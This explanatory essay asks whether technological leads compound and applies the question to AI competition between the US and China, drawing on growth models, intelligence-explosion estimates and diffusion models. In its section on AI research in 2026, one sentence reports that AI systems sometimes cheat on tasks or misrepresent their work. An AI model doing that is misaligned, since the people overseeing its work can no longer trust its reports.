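# How technological leads accumulate, and what the AI gap does to the balance of power

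## The claim that technological leads build on themselves

People who study competition between states disagree about what happens after one state gets ahead in technology. Some think leads build on themselves, with each advance making the next one easier, so that the leader pulls away and in time gains power over the states behind it. Others think leads wear off as rivals copy what worked, find counters to it and catch up. The argument is much older than artificial intelligence, but AI has made it more urgent. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), a report from the American policy research institute RAND, describes the same disagreement over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most of the mental work people do. One camp expects rivals to invest, imitate and shift resources until an early lead erodes. The other suspects that AGI may differ from earlier technologies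 in ways that would let a leader entrench itself permanently.

Experts seem to be split over whether the ability to build the most advanced AI will be concentrated or widespread, with few in between. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports a survey that the Council on Foreign Relations ran between April and June 2026, with 362 responses. Asked how many actors would be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035, 46% said two or three and the other 54% said dozens. Only a tenth of the answers fell near the middle of the scale. The respondents were mostly North American, and the council did not try to draw a representative sample. The question also bears only indirectly on whether leads build on themselves, since a world in which the United States and China were exactly level would still count as "concentrated".

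Government policy depends on whether technological leads build on themselves. Sullivan and Feldman point out in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026) that those who want to prioritize advancing the AI frontier assume breakthroughs will compound and be hard to replicate, while those who want to spread American systems abroad often assume the opposite.

### The terms of the dispute

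The balance of power is the distribution among states of the means to coerce, resist and influence one another. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz (2018) argues that technology changes this balance mainly through armies and economies. It helps states win wars and builds the economic strength they need to stay militarily superior. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), adds a third way technology changes the balance, through a government's ability to understand and adapt to its surroundings.

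A technology gap is the difference in technical capability between a leading state and a following one. People usually quote it as a calendar lag, the time since the leader was where the follower is now, as in "six months behind". If progress speeds up, a follower that stays exactly six months behind in time falls further behind in capability. The gap also doesn't determine which state is stronger. Horowitz points out that every country in mid-19th-century Europe had railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time. Prussia gained power without a lead in the technology itself because its army was the first to work out how to combine these technologies to move force quickly.

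A first-mover advantage is the benefit of having a capability before rivals do, and it may be temporary. Horowitz gives the example of the machine gun, which helped the attacker when only one side had it. Once both sides had it, along with barbed wire, it helped produce the trench stalemate of the First World War. Diffusion and obsolescence erode such advantages. Diffusion is the spread of a technology to others through publication, trade, imitation, espionage or independent discovery. Obsolescence is the loss of a capability's military value once rivals have copied, countered or surpassed it.

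How fast all this happens depends on the kind of technology. A stealth aircraft has one purpose, while electricity is a general-purpose technology, one that is used nearly everywhere in an economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Ding and Dafoe, in *Engines of power*, put AI in the same class and complain that military scholars repeat the comparison with electricity without working out its implications. The classification does not clearly favour either camp. A lead in a general-purpose technology could bring advantages in every industry and every branch of the armed forces. But these technologies also have commercial buyers, and commercial technologies tend to spread quickly. Railways carried armies, but the profits from shipping goods helped spread them around the world, and no state could keep a lasting edge.

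Three more terms are specific to AI. Compute is the computing power that developers need to train and run AI models. *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, calls compute the most important ingredient in AI development. A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given time, so a model loses that status when enough better ones appear. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can download and run. Once a company has published the parameters, it has no practical way to take them back. The Chinese firm Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and published its parameters in July 2026. In CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations judged it the best open-weight model then available.

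### Four premises

The argument that a state with a technological lead will have growing power over the others depends on four premises, which writers on both sides tend not to separate.

*Accumulation* is the premise that an advance makes further advances easier, by supplying knowledge and tools or by earning money for more research. Anthropic is unusually explicit in applying it to AI. It argues that more chips let a laboratory run more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, and that the resulting models help build their successors, so that "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage, and from there into a durable lead". By September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive thought this was well under way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building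 the next generation of AI. The extreme case is an intelligence explosion, a hypothesised period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that progress feeds on itself.

*Retention* is the premise that the leader gains more from each of its discoveries than its rivals do, even if some of the benefit leaks to them. Two law professors, Arbel and Tokson (2026), deny this for AI. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, they argue that a leader's success often pulls its rivals forward because it shows them which line of research works. Their main example is o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model. OpenAI said little about its methods when it released o1 in September 2024, but the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released a model of the same type four months later. Arbel and Tokson accept that leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines have lasted for decades, and attribute this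 to factories, capital and craft knowledge that nobody can download.

Someone can believe that technological leads build on themselves and still worry about losing them. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) expects AI to speed up AI research but calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal models, copy algorithmic secrets or use distillation (training one model on the outputs of another).

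*Durability* is the premise that the advantage survives after the capabilities behind it become obsolete. This requires the leader to replace its capabilities faster than rivals make them worthless. Copying threatens durability as it does retention, but durability can fail even when nobody has copied anything. *National Power After AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues that major innovations change the worth of what states already own. The Industrial Revolution made access to certain resources and industrial capacity central to national power, and the railway was a windfall for countries rich in the raw materials of steel. A state may therefore lose ground because something it was good at no longer matters.

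*Conversion* is the premise that a state can turn a technical lead into economic or military power in time to matter. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but its admirals were committed to battleships and at first saw carriers as a way to launch spotter planes for the battleships. The American and Japanese navies used the carrier as a floating airfield and changed naval warfare. Horowitz uses the case to illustrate adoption capacity, the money and organisational ability a state needs to use a new technology effectively.

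Estimates of how long conversion will take with AI differ widely. Anthropic expects a government that controls a new model to field its military capabilities "in weeks, not years". Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who writes the ChinAI newsletter, replied in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that electricity took decades to transform armed forces, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. Ding allows that AI could be different, especially if it speeds up its own development, but still expects armies and companies to take time to reorganise.

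An invented case shows how much the argument needs all four premises. Norland and Sarre both want control of the same strait, and each scores 100 on a scale of skill at finding submarines. Norland's laboratories then make a breakthrough that raises its score by 10 points. Suppose every premise holds. The new sensors help Norland's engineers design better ones, and Sarre learns only part of what they discover. Norland replaces its sensors faster than Sarre finds ways to evade them, and the navy fits them to its ships before the dispute reaches a crisis. The gap grows every year, and Sarre eventually backs down.

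If any one of the premises fails, Norland does not gain growing power over Sarre, though in most cases it may still get something out of its breakthrough. Without accumulation, both states go on adding 10 points a year, and after ten years Norland leads by 210 to 200, a smaller proportional advantage than the 110 to 100 it began with. Without retention, Norland may progress as quickly as it hoped, but Sarre's engineers read the papers, hire a few of the people who wrote them, and improve just as fast. Without durability, Sarre builds submarines that the sensors cannot hear, so Norland's lead in sensors no longer helps it find them. Without conversion, the sensors work well on the test range, but the navy needs eight years to install them and a crisis comes in the third year.

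An argument that needs four premises to be true is also less likely to hold than it sounds. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance, and treated them as independent, should give all four together only about 41%. With AI the premises are probably not independent, though it is hard to say whether this raises or lowers the combined probability. A system that speeds up research might also speed up military adoption, which would help conversion. But once that system is on sale, rivals could distil it, which would make retention harder.

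### The strong and weak versions

The strong version of the claim is that a small lead becomes permanent dominance. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "dominance doctrine" and traces it through its supporters' writings. They argue that once AI can do most AI research, the gap between the leader and everyone else can only grow, and at an increasing rate. They expect the leader to then use its AI to develop weapons and defences that let it disarm its opponents easily. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls that position a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to dominate the world.

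Several people close to the industry have made similar claims. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *Situational Awareness*, thought it plausible that in a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive". Dan Hendrycks and co-authors suggested that if only one state had superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks), it might overwhelm others as the conquistadors did the Aztecs. Anthropic told investors in a pitch deck, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

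The hedges in these statements are easy to miss. Aschenbrenner's claim depends on a rapid intelligence explosion. Amodei's best-known remark on the subject, from January 2025, is that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" (reproduced in 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important*). He offered this as a possibility, directly after saying it was unclear whether the United States would remain the only country with such models.

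In the weak version, leads add up, so a country that stays ahead for many years may become much stronger than its rivals, but it can still lose its advantage through bad policy, theft or a change in the technology. Much of Anthropic's 2026 paper fits this version, although the company's pitch deck does not. The company rejects the idea of a finish line, describes "an ongoing contest for advantage", and hopes that the United States and its allies can secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, which it thinks they could squander. Parrack also fits here, arguing that the real American edge is a roughly ninefold advantage in compute and that a few months' lead in research matters much less. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, argues that countries behind the United States and China will never catch up if building models continues to require colossal amounts of energy, compute and capital, and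 if AI learns to improve itself rapidly.

On the other side, Arbel and Tokson think an American lead is worth having but no different in kind from a lead in any other competitive industry. Ding, in ChinAI, expects AI to take perhaps ten years or more to substantially affect national power, so a short-lived lead would have little time to matter. Horowitz took neither side in 2018. He argued that military AI would spread quickly and give first movers little advantage if it grew out of commercial AI, but that countries already ahead would gain more if it came out of defence research or cost too much for most countries.

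The strong and weak versions of the claim need different evidence. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a summary of the RAND report of the same name, observes that history's commanding technological leads have always eroded, including Britain's monopoly in machinery and America's dominance in semiconductors. This record is evidence against the strong version, unless AI breaks the pattern. It is much weaker evidence against the weak version, which only requires a lead to grow for long enough to change who holds power, even if it later erodes. Its author also warns against confusing being ahead with pulling away. A state can be far ahead while the gap narrows, or barely ahead while it widens, so a single measurement of the gap cannot show whether the lead is growing.

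Governments may act on the strong version of the claim long before anyone knows whether it is true. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also at RAND, describe an all-out race to AGI driven by the expectation that whoever gets there first will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They consider such a race a serious danger to the United States. Their proposed strategy aims to make the country's AI industry harder to disrupt and to counter what rivals build, without depending on coming first.

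## Why one breakthrough makes the next one easier

Economists have several explanations for why one advance should make the next easier. They also have good evidence that most fields need more and more research to keep improving at the same rate. Both can be true if new knowledge helps researchers, but not enough to offset the growing difficulty of what is left to discover. AI could change this because it can add to the research workforce as well as to what researchers know.

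### New inventions from old ones

Most new technologies are combinations of existing ones. W. Brian Arthur, in *Where Darwin doesn't fit*, gives the example of GPS, which works out a position from the time signals take to reach it from four or more satellites. Engineers could build it only because they already had satellites, computer chips, radio equipment and atomic clocks. GPS then became a component that other inventors could use.

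Arthur, an economist at the Santa Fe Institute, tested the idea in 2005 with Wolfgang Polak, using simulated logic circuits. *An Experiment in Evolution* describes how the computer started with one very simple circuit and a list of useful functions, such as adding two numbers. At each step it wired existing circuits together at random, and any combination that performed a listed function became a building block for later steps. After about 250,000 steps, several runs had produced a circuit that adds two eight-digit binary numbers. More than 10^177,554 circuits could have the same number of inputs and outputs, and only one adds correctly, so a blind search would almost certainly have missed it. When Arthur and Polak took the simpler functions off the list, the complicated circuits never appeared. Arthur thinks radar might likewise not have developed without radio.

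In the simulation, little happened for long periods, then a key circuit appeared and several others followed quickly. Better circuits also replaced older ones, along with any parts that only the older ones used. These results are good evidence that intermediate inventions can be indispensable, but they don't show much about how fast real technology builds on itself, because Arthur and Polak wrote the list of needs and engineers, unlike the simulation, don't search at random.

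In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) built a model of economic growth on the same idea, comparing research to plant breeders crossing existing varieties to get better ones. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* retells another of Weitzman's examples, in which Edison tried thousands of filament materials with the rest of the light bulb before one worked.

The number of possible combinations grows extremely fast. If each ingredient can be in or out of a recipe, ten ingredients make 1,024 possible recipes and eleven make 2,048. But most recipes are no good. When the economist Paul Romer presented calculations like these, his colleague George Akerlof reportedly asked whether most of the combinations weren't "like chicken ice cream". Weitzman concluded that the ultimate limit on growth is people's ability to turn an abundance of possible ideas into usable ones.

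In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones (2021) worked out how much the best recipe improves as researchers test more of them. In the simplest version of the model, where outstanding recipes are very rare, each doubling of the number tested improves the best one by about the same fixed amount. Adding an ingredient doubles the number of possible recipes, so testing them all improves the best one by only that amount. To keep productivity growing at a steady percentage rate, researchers have to work through new ingredients at an ever faster pace.

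### Reuse, tools and suppliers

Many people can use the same idea at once, which isn't true of a machine or an hour of someone's work. Romer made this property central to the theory of economic growth. One example from AI is the residual connection, which lets information skip over layers of a neural network. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, point out that language models commonly use it, although the innovation drew heavily on work in computer vision. The vision researchers lost nothing when language researchers took it up. Rivals can reuse an idea just as easily, so this property helps advances accumulate but makes a lead harder to keep.

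Some inventions speed up research itself. Engineers design computer chips with software that runs on chips, so better chips allow better design tools, which help engineers design the next generation. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses this as a familiar example of a technological feedback loop. This loop is slow because a chip design has to go through years of manufacturing and construction before anyone can use it.

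Skills and suppliers also build up around an industry. Jones notes that the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto chips weigh 180 tons and combine inputs from 5,000 suppliers, including robotic arms and extraordinarily smooth mirrors. A company that already has those suppliers can ask them for a slightly better mirror, while a newcomer with a full set of drawings would still have to find someone who could make the first one.

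Accumulated knowledge can be a burden too. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) cites work by the economist Benjamin Jones showing that inventors now file their first patent at a later age and that research teams have grown. He attributes both trends to people having to learn more before they can add anything new.

### The idea equation

Charles Jones, the author of the recipe model, had put these opposing effects into one equation in 1995:

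dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^φ

A is the stock of existing knowledge, and dA/dt is the rate at which researchers add to it. L is research effort, for instance the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is a constant for each researcher's productivity. The sign ^ means "to the power of". The power λ (lambda) shows how much extra researchers help. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains that λ is normally at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate.

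The exponent φ (phi) shows how existing knowledge affects new discoveries. If φ is above zero, earlier discoveries make new ones easier, as radio did for radar. If it is zero, they make no difference to how much a researcher adds in a year. If it is below zero, they make new ones harder, because earlier researchers have already made the easy discoveries.

Suppose a field has 100 units of knowledge and a fixed number of researchers, who currently add 10 units a year. The table shows how many units they add each year once the total reaches 200.

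| φ | Units added per year | Growth rate | Long-run path |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 5 | 2.5% | Slower than a straight line |
| 0 | 10 | 5% | Straight line |
| 0.5 | 14 | 7% | Between a straight line and an exponential |
| 0.9 | 19 | 9.3% | Between a straight line and an exponential |
| 1 | 20 | 10% | Exponential |
| 1.5 | 28 | 14% | Faster and faster, infinite after 20 years |

The parameter φ measures how existing knowledge affects the rate of new discovery. If φ is above zero, each breakthrough makes the next one easier, in that the same number of researchers discover more each year as knowledge accumulates. But knowledge grows by a smaller percentage each year unless φ is at least 1. If φ is 0.5, doubling the stock of knowledge from 100 units to 200 raises yearly discoveries from 10 units to about 14, but growth slows from 10% to 7%.

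In practice, a φ just below 1 would be hard to distinguish from 1. At 0.9, knowledge would have to grow a thousandfold before the growth rate halved. In the long run, though, a permanent increase in the number of researchers permanently raises the growth rate if φ is exactly 1, whereas if φ is even slightly lower, the increase raises growth only for a while, and growth then fades unless the number of researchers keeps rising.

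If the value is above 1, a fixed group of researchers would produce faster and faster growth, until the equation reached infinity on a particular date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to literally happen. But the equation could still describe events well for a time, including a very large rise in capability, until growth hits some limit.

### Ideas are getting harder to find

Bloom and colleagues tested the assumption, common in growth theory, that φ is 1. They measured research productivity by dividing a field's percentage growth by its number of researchers, adjusted for what researchers cost. If φ were 1 and researchers did not make each other less productive, this figure would stay constant, but it fell in almost every case they studied.

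Computer chips are the best-known case studied by Bloom and colleagues. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for nearly half a century, or around 35% growth a year. By the time of the study, keeping this up took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, and research productivity had fallen by an average of 6.8% a year. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity also fell by about 5% a year in work on crop yields, and at a similar rate in work on treatments for cancer and heart disease. In company data, which they considered less reliable, it fell at more than 85% of firms.

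Research productivity has fallen across the American economy as a whole, as well as within individual fields. Since the 1930s, research effort has risen 23-fold and research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. If new fields were making up for the decline of old ones, as when electric power followed steam, productivity might have fallen in every field and still held up across the economy.

The paper's title overstates how strongly the finding counts against accumulation. Bloom and colleagues count a constant percentage improvement as a constant flow of ideas, and they admit that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" If we ignore duplicated effort, their chip figures give a φ of 1 − 6.8/35, or about 0.8, which is well above zero. Earlier discoveries made chip designers more productive, but not enough to sustain 35% growth without a lot of hiring.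 The same calculation for the whole economy gives a φ below zero, since research productivity fell by more than 5% a year and the economy's overall productivity grew more slowly than that. These figures depend on how knowledge is measured, so they suggest that fields differ but don't rank them precisely.

On this evidence, steady technological progress has depended on a growing research effort. The extra researchers came from bigger populations, more education and more money. Better technology helped pay for these researchers, but it did not directly add to their number.

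### When AI does the research

Better AI software can add researchers directly. In Ord's simplest case, AI research labour equals the available compute multiplied by the software's efficiency. A laboratory whose software becomes twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so L in Jones's equation rises in proportion to A.

If AI does all the research and compute stays fixed, the exponent on A rises from φ to φ + λ. Percentage growth then speeds up if φ + λ is above 1, which is a much easier condition to meet than φ alone being above 1. For example, if φ is 0.5 and λ is 0.8, percentage growth slows down with a fixed number of human researchers but speeds up with AI researchers, because the exponent is then 1.3.

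Researchers usually express the condition as r, the number of times software quality doubles when research input doubles once, which equals λ divided by (1 − φ). If r is below 1, the feedback fades. If it is exactly 1, progress continues at a constant rate, and if it is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* explains why a feedback loop alone is not enough for acceleration. An economy uses some of its goods to build machines that make more goods, but its growth accelerates only if each doubling takes less time than the last, despite being twice as large.

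In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson judged it possible that r is above 1, though the evidence was imperfect and mixed. Ho and Whitfill made new estimates the same year for the research group Epoch AI, measuring research input by the number of published papers and output by improvements in software efficiency. Their central estimates of r were between 1.2 and 1.9 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The 90% range was 1.1 to 3.2 for language models, but it included values well below 1 for the other two fields.

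Chan and colleagues calculated what such numbers would mean if AI took over all AI research and nothing else slowed it down. They started from an estimate that software improvements double the efficiency of training every 4.5 months. Each doubling would take about 76% as long as the last, so the second would take 3.4 months and the third 2.6. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth at the old pace would take around five weeks.

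The calculation uses a strangely high λ of 1.40, meaning that twice as many researchers would get more than twice as much done. The usual assumption is that they would get less than twice as much done, because some of their work would be duplicated. Ho and Whitfill assumed that software had improved at a constant rate, which let them estimate r but made it hard to separate λ from φ. Keeping r the same and lowering λ to 1 stretches the 17 months to about 23. That would still be a dramatic acceleration, so the more important uncertainty is whether r is above 1.

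Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that their data are weak. Counting papers on language models leaves out the work in computer vision that language models borrowed from. Jones's equation was also meant for economies in which research grows by a few percent a year. It sets no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so taken literally it implies that an enormous number of AI researchers would make almost unlimited progress in five minutes.

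AI researchers have been fairly sceptical of explosive growth. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites a survey of them in which the median respondent gave a 20% chance of explosive growth two years after the arrival of high-level machine intelligence. The paper itself considers the returns to software research plausibly high enough for such growth.

### The compute bottleneck

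AI research relies heavily on experiments, and a larger AI workforce cannot run more of them without more compute or experiments that need less of it. To examine this constraint, Ho and Whitfill made a second set of estimates based on OpenAI between 2022 and 2025. The company's compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of AI training improved about threefold. If compute accounts for two thirds of research input, as they guess, r is about 0.96, slightly below the threshold.

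The chip bottleneck lowers these estimates. In an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, the AI workforce multiplies while the stock of chips barely changes. Only a third of the research input grows, which cuts r to a third. Even the estimates based on papers then fall to roughly 0.4 to 0.6, so the feedback fades.

The size of the cut depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) studies this question. Chan and colleagues conclude from it that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient software would let a laboratory run each experiment on fewer chips, but it would make frontier training more efficient by the same proportion, so the experiments would still have to grow to match.

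One reply is that researchers can learn a lot from small experiments. They already extrapolate from very small models to much larger ones, and AI researchers might find better ways of doing so. They might also find approaches that need less compute, or work out improvements without experiments. But some important ideas show their value only at scale. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, brings much larger gains when developers train with a lot of compute than when they don't. Growing compute may also have contributed more to past software progress than the estimates of r allow for, which would make those estimates too high.

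The available data don't settle this. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much they discover, which would be more informative than more estimates from published papers. AI companies could also check how often ideas that worked in small experiments also worked in their largest models.

Time could constrain even a company with plenty of chips. A frontier training run can take three months or more. Ord shows that the runaway curve in Jones's equation requires the time between AI generations to shrink towards zero. If every generation takes at least some fixed time, progress cannot reach infinity by a particular date, however large each improvement is. But progress could still be faster than exponential and cause an upheaval. Developers can also improve an existing model after its main training run, which shortens the wait for a better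 model.

### AI research in 2026

By 2026 AI was doing much of the day-to-day work of building AI. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from the low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, according to company figures reported by Chan and colleagues. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. In 2023 AI systems could finish AI research tasks that take experts seconds, and by 2026 they could finish tasks that take experts hours or days. If the trend since 2024 continues, they will manage projects that take experts several months by mid-2028.

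AI could supply a very large research workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could generate about 10 trillion tokens (the pieces of text that language models produce) per day. AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours, so that output would equal the work of 20 million researchers, though the true number could be about ten times higher or lower. This assumes expert-level AI that costs no more to run than today's systems. No such AI existed as of September 2026. GPT-6, for instance, failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people could complete.

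Some results went well beyond routine coding. Chan and colleagues cite work from April 2026 in which AI systems, on their own, found better solutions to an AI safety research problem than human experts had. In another project, an automated pipeline generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, though workshops can be less strict than the main conference. These results are stronger evidence that AI can do original research than that it is speeding up its own development, because solving a safety problem or getting a paper accepted does not in itself make the next AI system more capable.

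Choosing what to work on is a separate skill. In some situations, AI already predicts better than experts which research ideas will work and which next steps are worth taking, according to studies that Chan and colleagues cite. But AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, so people still have to step in. A high benchmark score also does not always mean that a company gets more done.

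Mathematics is well suited to AI because a computer can check a finished proof. Recent progress in mathematics and coding has relied on models learning from quick checks of their own attempts. In biology, advances may have to wait for experiments that are slower, more expensive and harder to interpret. Chan and colleagues therefore leave open how widely this approach will work, and they accept that AI could become superhuman at mathematics long before it is superhuman in general.

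Some mathematical results can help improve AI. Training a neural network consists largely of multiplying matrices, and in 2022 researchers used AI to design a more efficient way to multiply them. Ord counts this as a minor example of AI helping to build AI. But a method that is better on paper does not necessarily speed up training, because one that is faster for enormous matrices can be slower at the sizes chips handle.

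An AI agent can change training code, run it and see whether the model improves. Because this feedback is quick, Chan and colleagues expect AI research to be among the first kinds of work that AI automates. Deciding which large experiment deserves several months of compute gives much slower feedback. If such decisions take up a tenth of a project's time and AI cannot speed them up, the project can go at most ten times as fast, however quickly AI does everything else. Chan and colleagues cite modelling by Davidson and others in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research overcomes such bottlenecks, but nobody has good data on which tasks will resist automation or for how long.

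Chan and colleagues judged in September 2026 that the productivity gains from AI were not yet large enough to set off an intelligence explosion, though newer systems were probably getting close. The share of code written by AI is a poor measure of how close they are, because a company can automate most of its programming and still have to wait for experiments to finish. A better sign would be software efficiency doubling in less and less time while staff and compute stayed roughly constant. AI companies have kept adding both, so faster progress in 2026 is not enough to show that AI research has begun to accelerate itself.

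## When a lead between two states grows, holds or shrinks

If AI research begins to speed itself up, it might do so in more than one country. Whether the lead then grows depends on how fast each side improves and how much the follower learns from the leader. It also depends on how the lead is measured, because it can grow by one measure and shrink by another.

### Three measures of a lead

A lead can be measured as a difference, a ratio or a calendar lag. In the earlier example, Norland and Sarre both added 10 points a year. Norland stayed 10 points and one year ahead, but the ratio of Norland's score to Sarre's fell from 1.1 to 1.05 over ten years.

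A lead that stays the same in months can still grow in capability. If capability doubles every six months and the follower is seven months behind, the leader is about 2.2 times as capable (2^(7/6)). If both sides speed up until capability doubles every two months, and the follower stays seven months behind, the leader is about 11 times as capable (2^(7/2)). With the leader's capability set at 100, the follower's is 45 in the first case and 9 in the second.

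The table shows what happens to the other two measures when the calendar lag stays the same.

| How both sides improve | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| By a fixed amount each year | Stays the same | Shrinks |
| By a fixed percentage each year (exponential growth) | Grows | Stays the same |
| By a rising percentage each year | Grows | Grows |

The best way to measure a lead depends on the purpose. Ratios suit things people can count, such as chips or income, where twice as much has a clear meaning. They suit test scores less well, because a model that scores 80% is not necessarily twice as capable as one that scores 40%. A calendar lag avoids this problem, since observers only have to agree on when each side reached the same level, but it doesn't show how much the leader has done since then.

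### Growth that speeds up

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) points out that when growth is faster than exponential, a lead widens even if both sides follow the same path. In its toy example, the size of an economy is e^(t²), where t is time and e is about 2.72, and one country starts one period ahead. The leader's economy is about 20 times as large as the follower's when the follower reaches t = 1, and about 150 times as large when the follower reaches t = 2. The follower stays one period behind, but the ratio grows because each period multiplies an economy by more than the one before.

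Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) makes a related argument about national economies. If AI and robots could do both mental and physical work, a country could turn its output into more labour, and that labour into more output, so larger economies would grow faster than smaller ones. Under the piece's growth formula, a country that started with twice its rival's output would have six times its rival's output by the time its own had grown fivefold.

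Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world. If countries trade extensively, their growth depends on the size of their whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the other three quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc would therefore need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. Forethought thinks the United States could pass half. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. The United States and its allies already produce more than half.

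Forethought takes technological diffusion more seriously as an objection. The leader has to discover each new technology, while others can copy it. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it makes a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading.

### When the follower learns from the leader

A simple way to include diffusion is to assume that the follower closes a fixed share of the gap every month. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, does this to study how long the United States and China could sustain a pause in AI development. The follower's progress comes from two sources:

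follower's monthly progress = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

Here δ (delta) is the share of the gap that diffusion closes in a month. In Gan's full model, the follower's own research speeds up as it gets more compute and better models. But the main result is easier to see if research runs at a constant speed on both sides. Call the leader's speed ν (nu) and the speed of the follower's own research a. The leader adds ν to the gap each month, while the follower takes away a through research and δ times the gap through diffusion. The gap settles where these balance:

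gap = (ν − a) / δ

Suppose the leader advances by 1 unit a month, the follower's own research adds 0.5 units a month, and diffusion closes 10% of the gap each month. The gap settles at 5 units, where diffusion offsets the 0.5 units a month by which the leader outpaces the follower's research. That is five months of the leader's progress. If the leader speeds up to 3 units a month and the follower's research stays the same, the gap settles at 25 units, or about eight months of progress at the leader's new pace.

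| Leader's speed (units a month) | Gap (units) | Calendar lag (months) | Time to catch up if the leader stops (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 25 | 8.3 | 18 |
| 10 | 95 | 9.5 | 30 |

In every row the follower ends up moving as fast as the leader, because a wider gap gives it more to learn from. So a leader that keeps a constant advantage in speed gets a bigger lead, but the lead eventually levels off. In this example, the calendar lag stays below ten months however fast the leader moves. When the rate of diffusion is fixed, the lag is therefore a poor guide to how far ahead a fast-moving leader is.

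The lag is even more misleading just after the leader speeds up. When the leader in the example goes from 1 unit a month to 3, the lag falls at first, from five months to under four, while the gap more than doubles. The lag falls because the follower now has more to copy, so it repeats the progress the leader made at its old speed in less time than the leader took. An observer who looked only at the lag could conclude that the follower was catching up.

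Diffusion also changes the earlier example, in which the ratio jumped from 2.2 to 11 on the assumption that the follower stayed seven months behind. Suppose instead that the follower does no research of its own and closes 10% of the gap each month. When the leader's capability doubles every six months, the ratio settles at about 2.2 and the lag at just under seven months, much as before. When it doubles every two months, the ratio settles at 4.5 and the lag at about four months. The leader still gains a lot from speeding up, but less than half as much as with a fixed lag.

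A leader that slows keeps its lead as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. If the leader stops, the follower needs longer than the calendar lag to catch up, because it has less left to copy as the gap closes. With numbers Gan chose to represent AI, the follower starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. In this example, diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap per month and supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress.

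Gan calculated these last two figures from the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time, which are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes AI scenarios. Both figures are also sensitive to the lag. In a simpler version of the calculation, diffusion accounts for 94% of the follower's progress if the lag is four months and 58% if it is eight.

Halving the rate of diffusion from 10% to 5% in the constant-speed example would double the gap. The rate could also change just as AI research speeds up. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that leaks and spying would fall sharply once AI systems replaced human researchers, because no people would know the important secrets. If so, the gap would widen both because the leader sped up and because the follower learned less from it. But the follower might also use AI to copy faster,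 which would tend to narrow the gap.

### RAND's three gaps

Gan's equation covers only AI capability. A leader can also earn money from its technology, spend the money on hardware and learn from wider use, so economic success might sustain a lead that diffusion would otherwise erode. RAND uses the term decisive economic advantage for a lead that economic feedback keeps widening until the follower can no longer restore the balance in time to matter. Unlike Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, it does not imply that the leader can force others to do anything.

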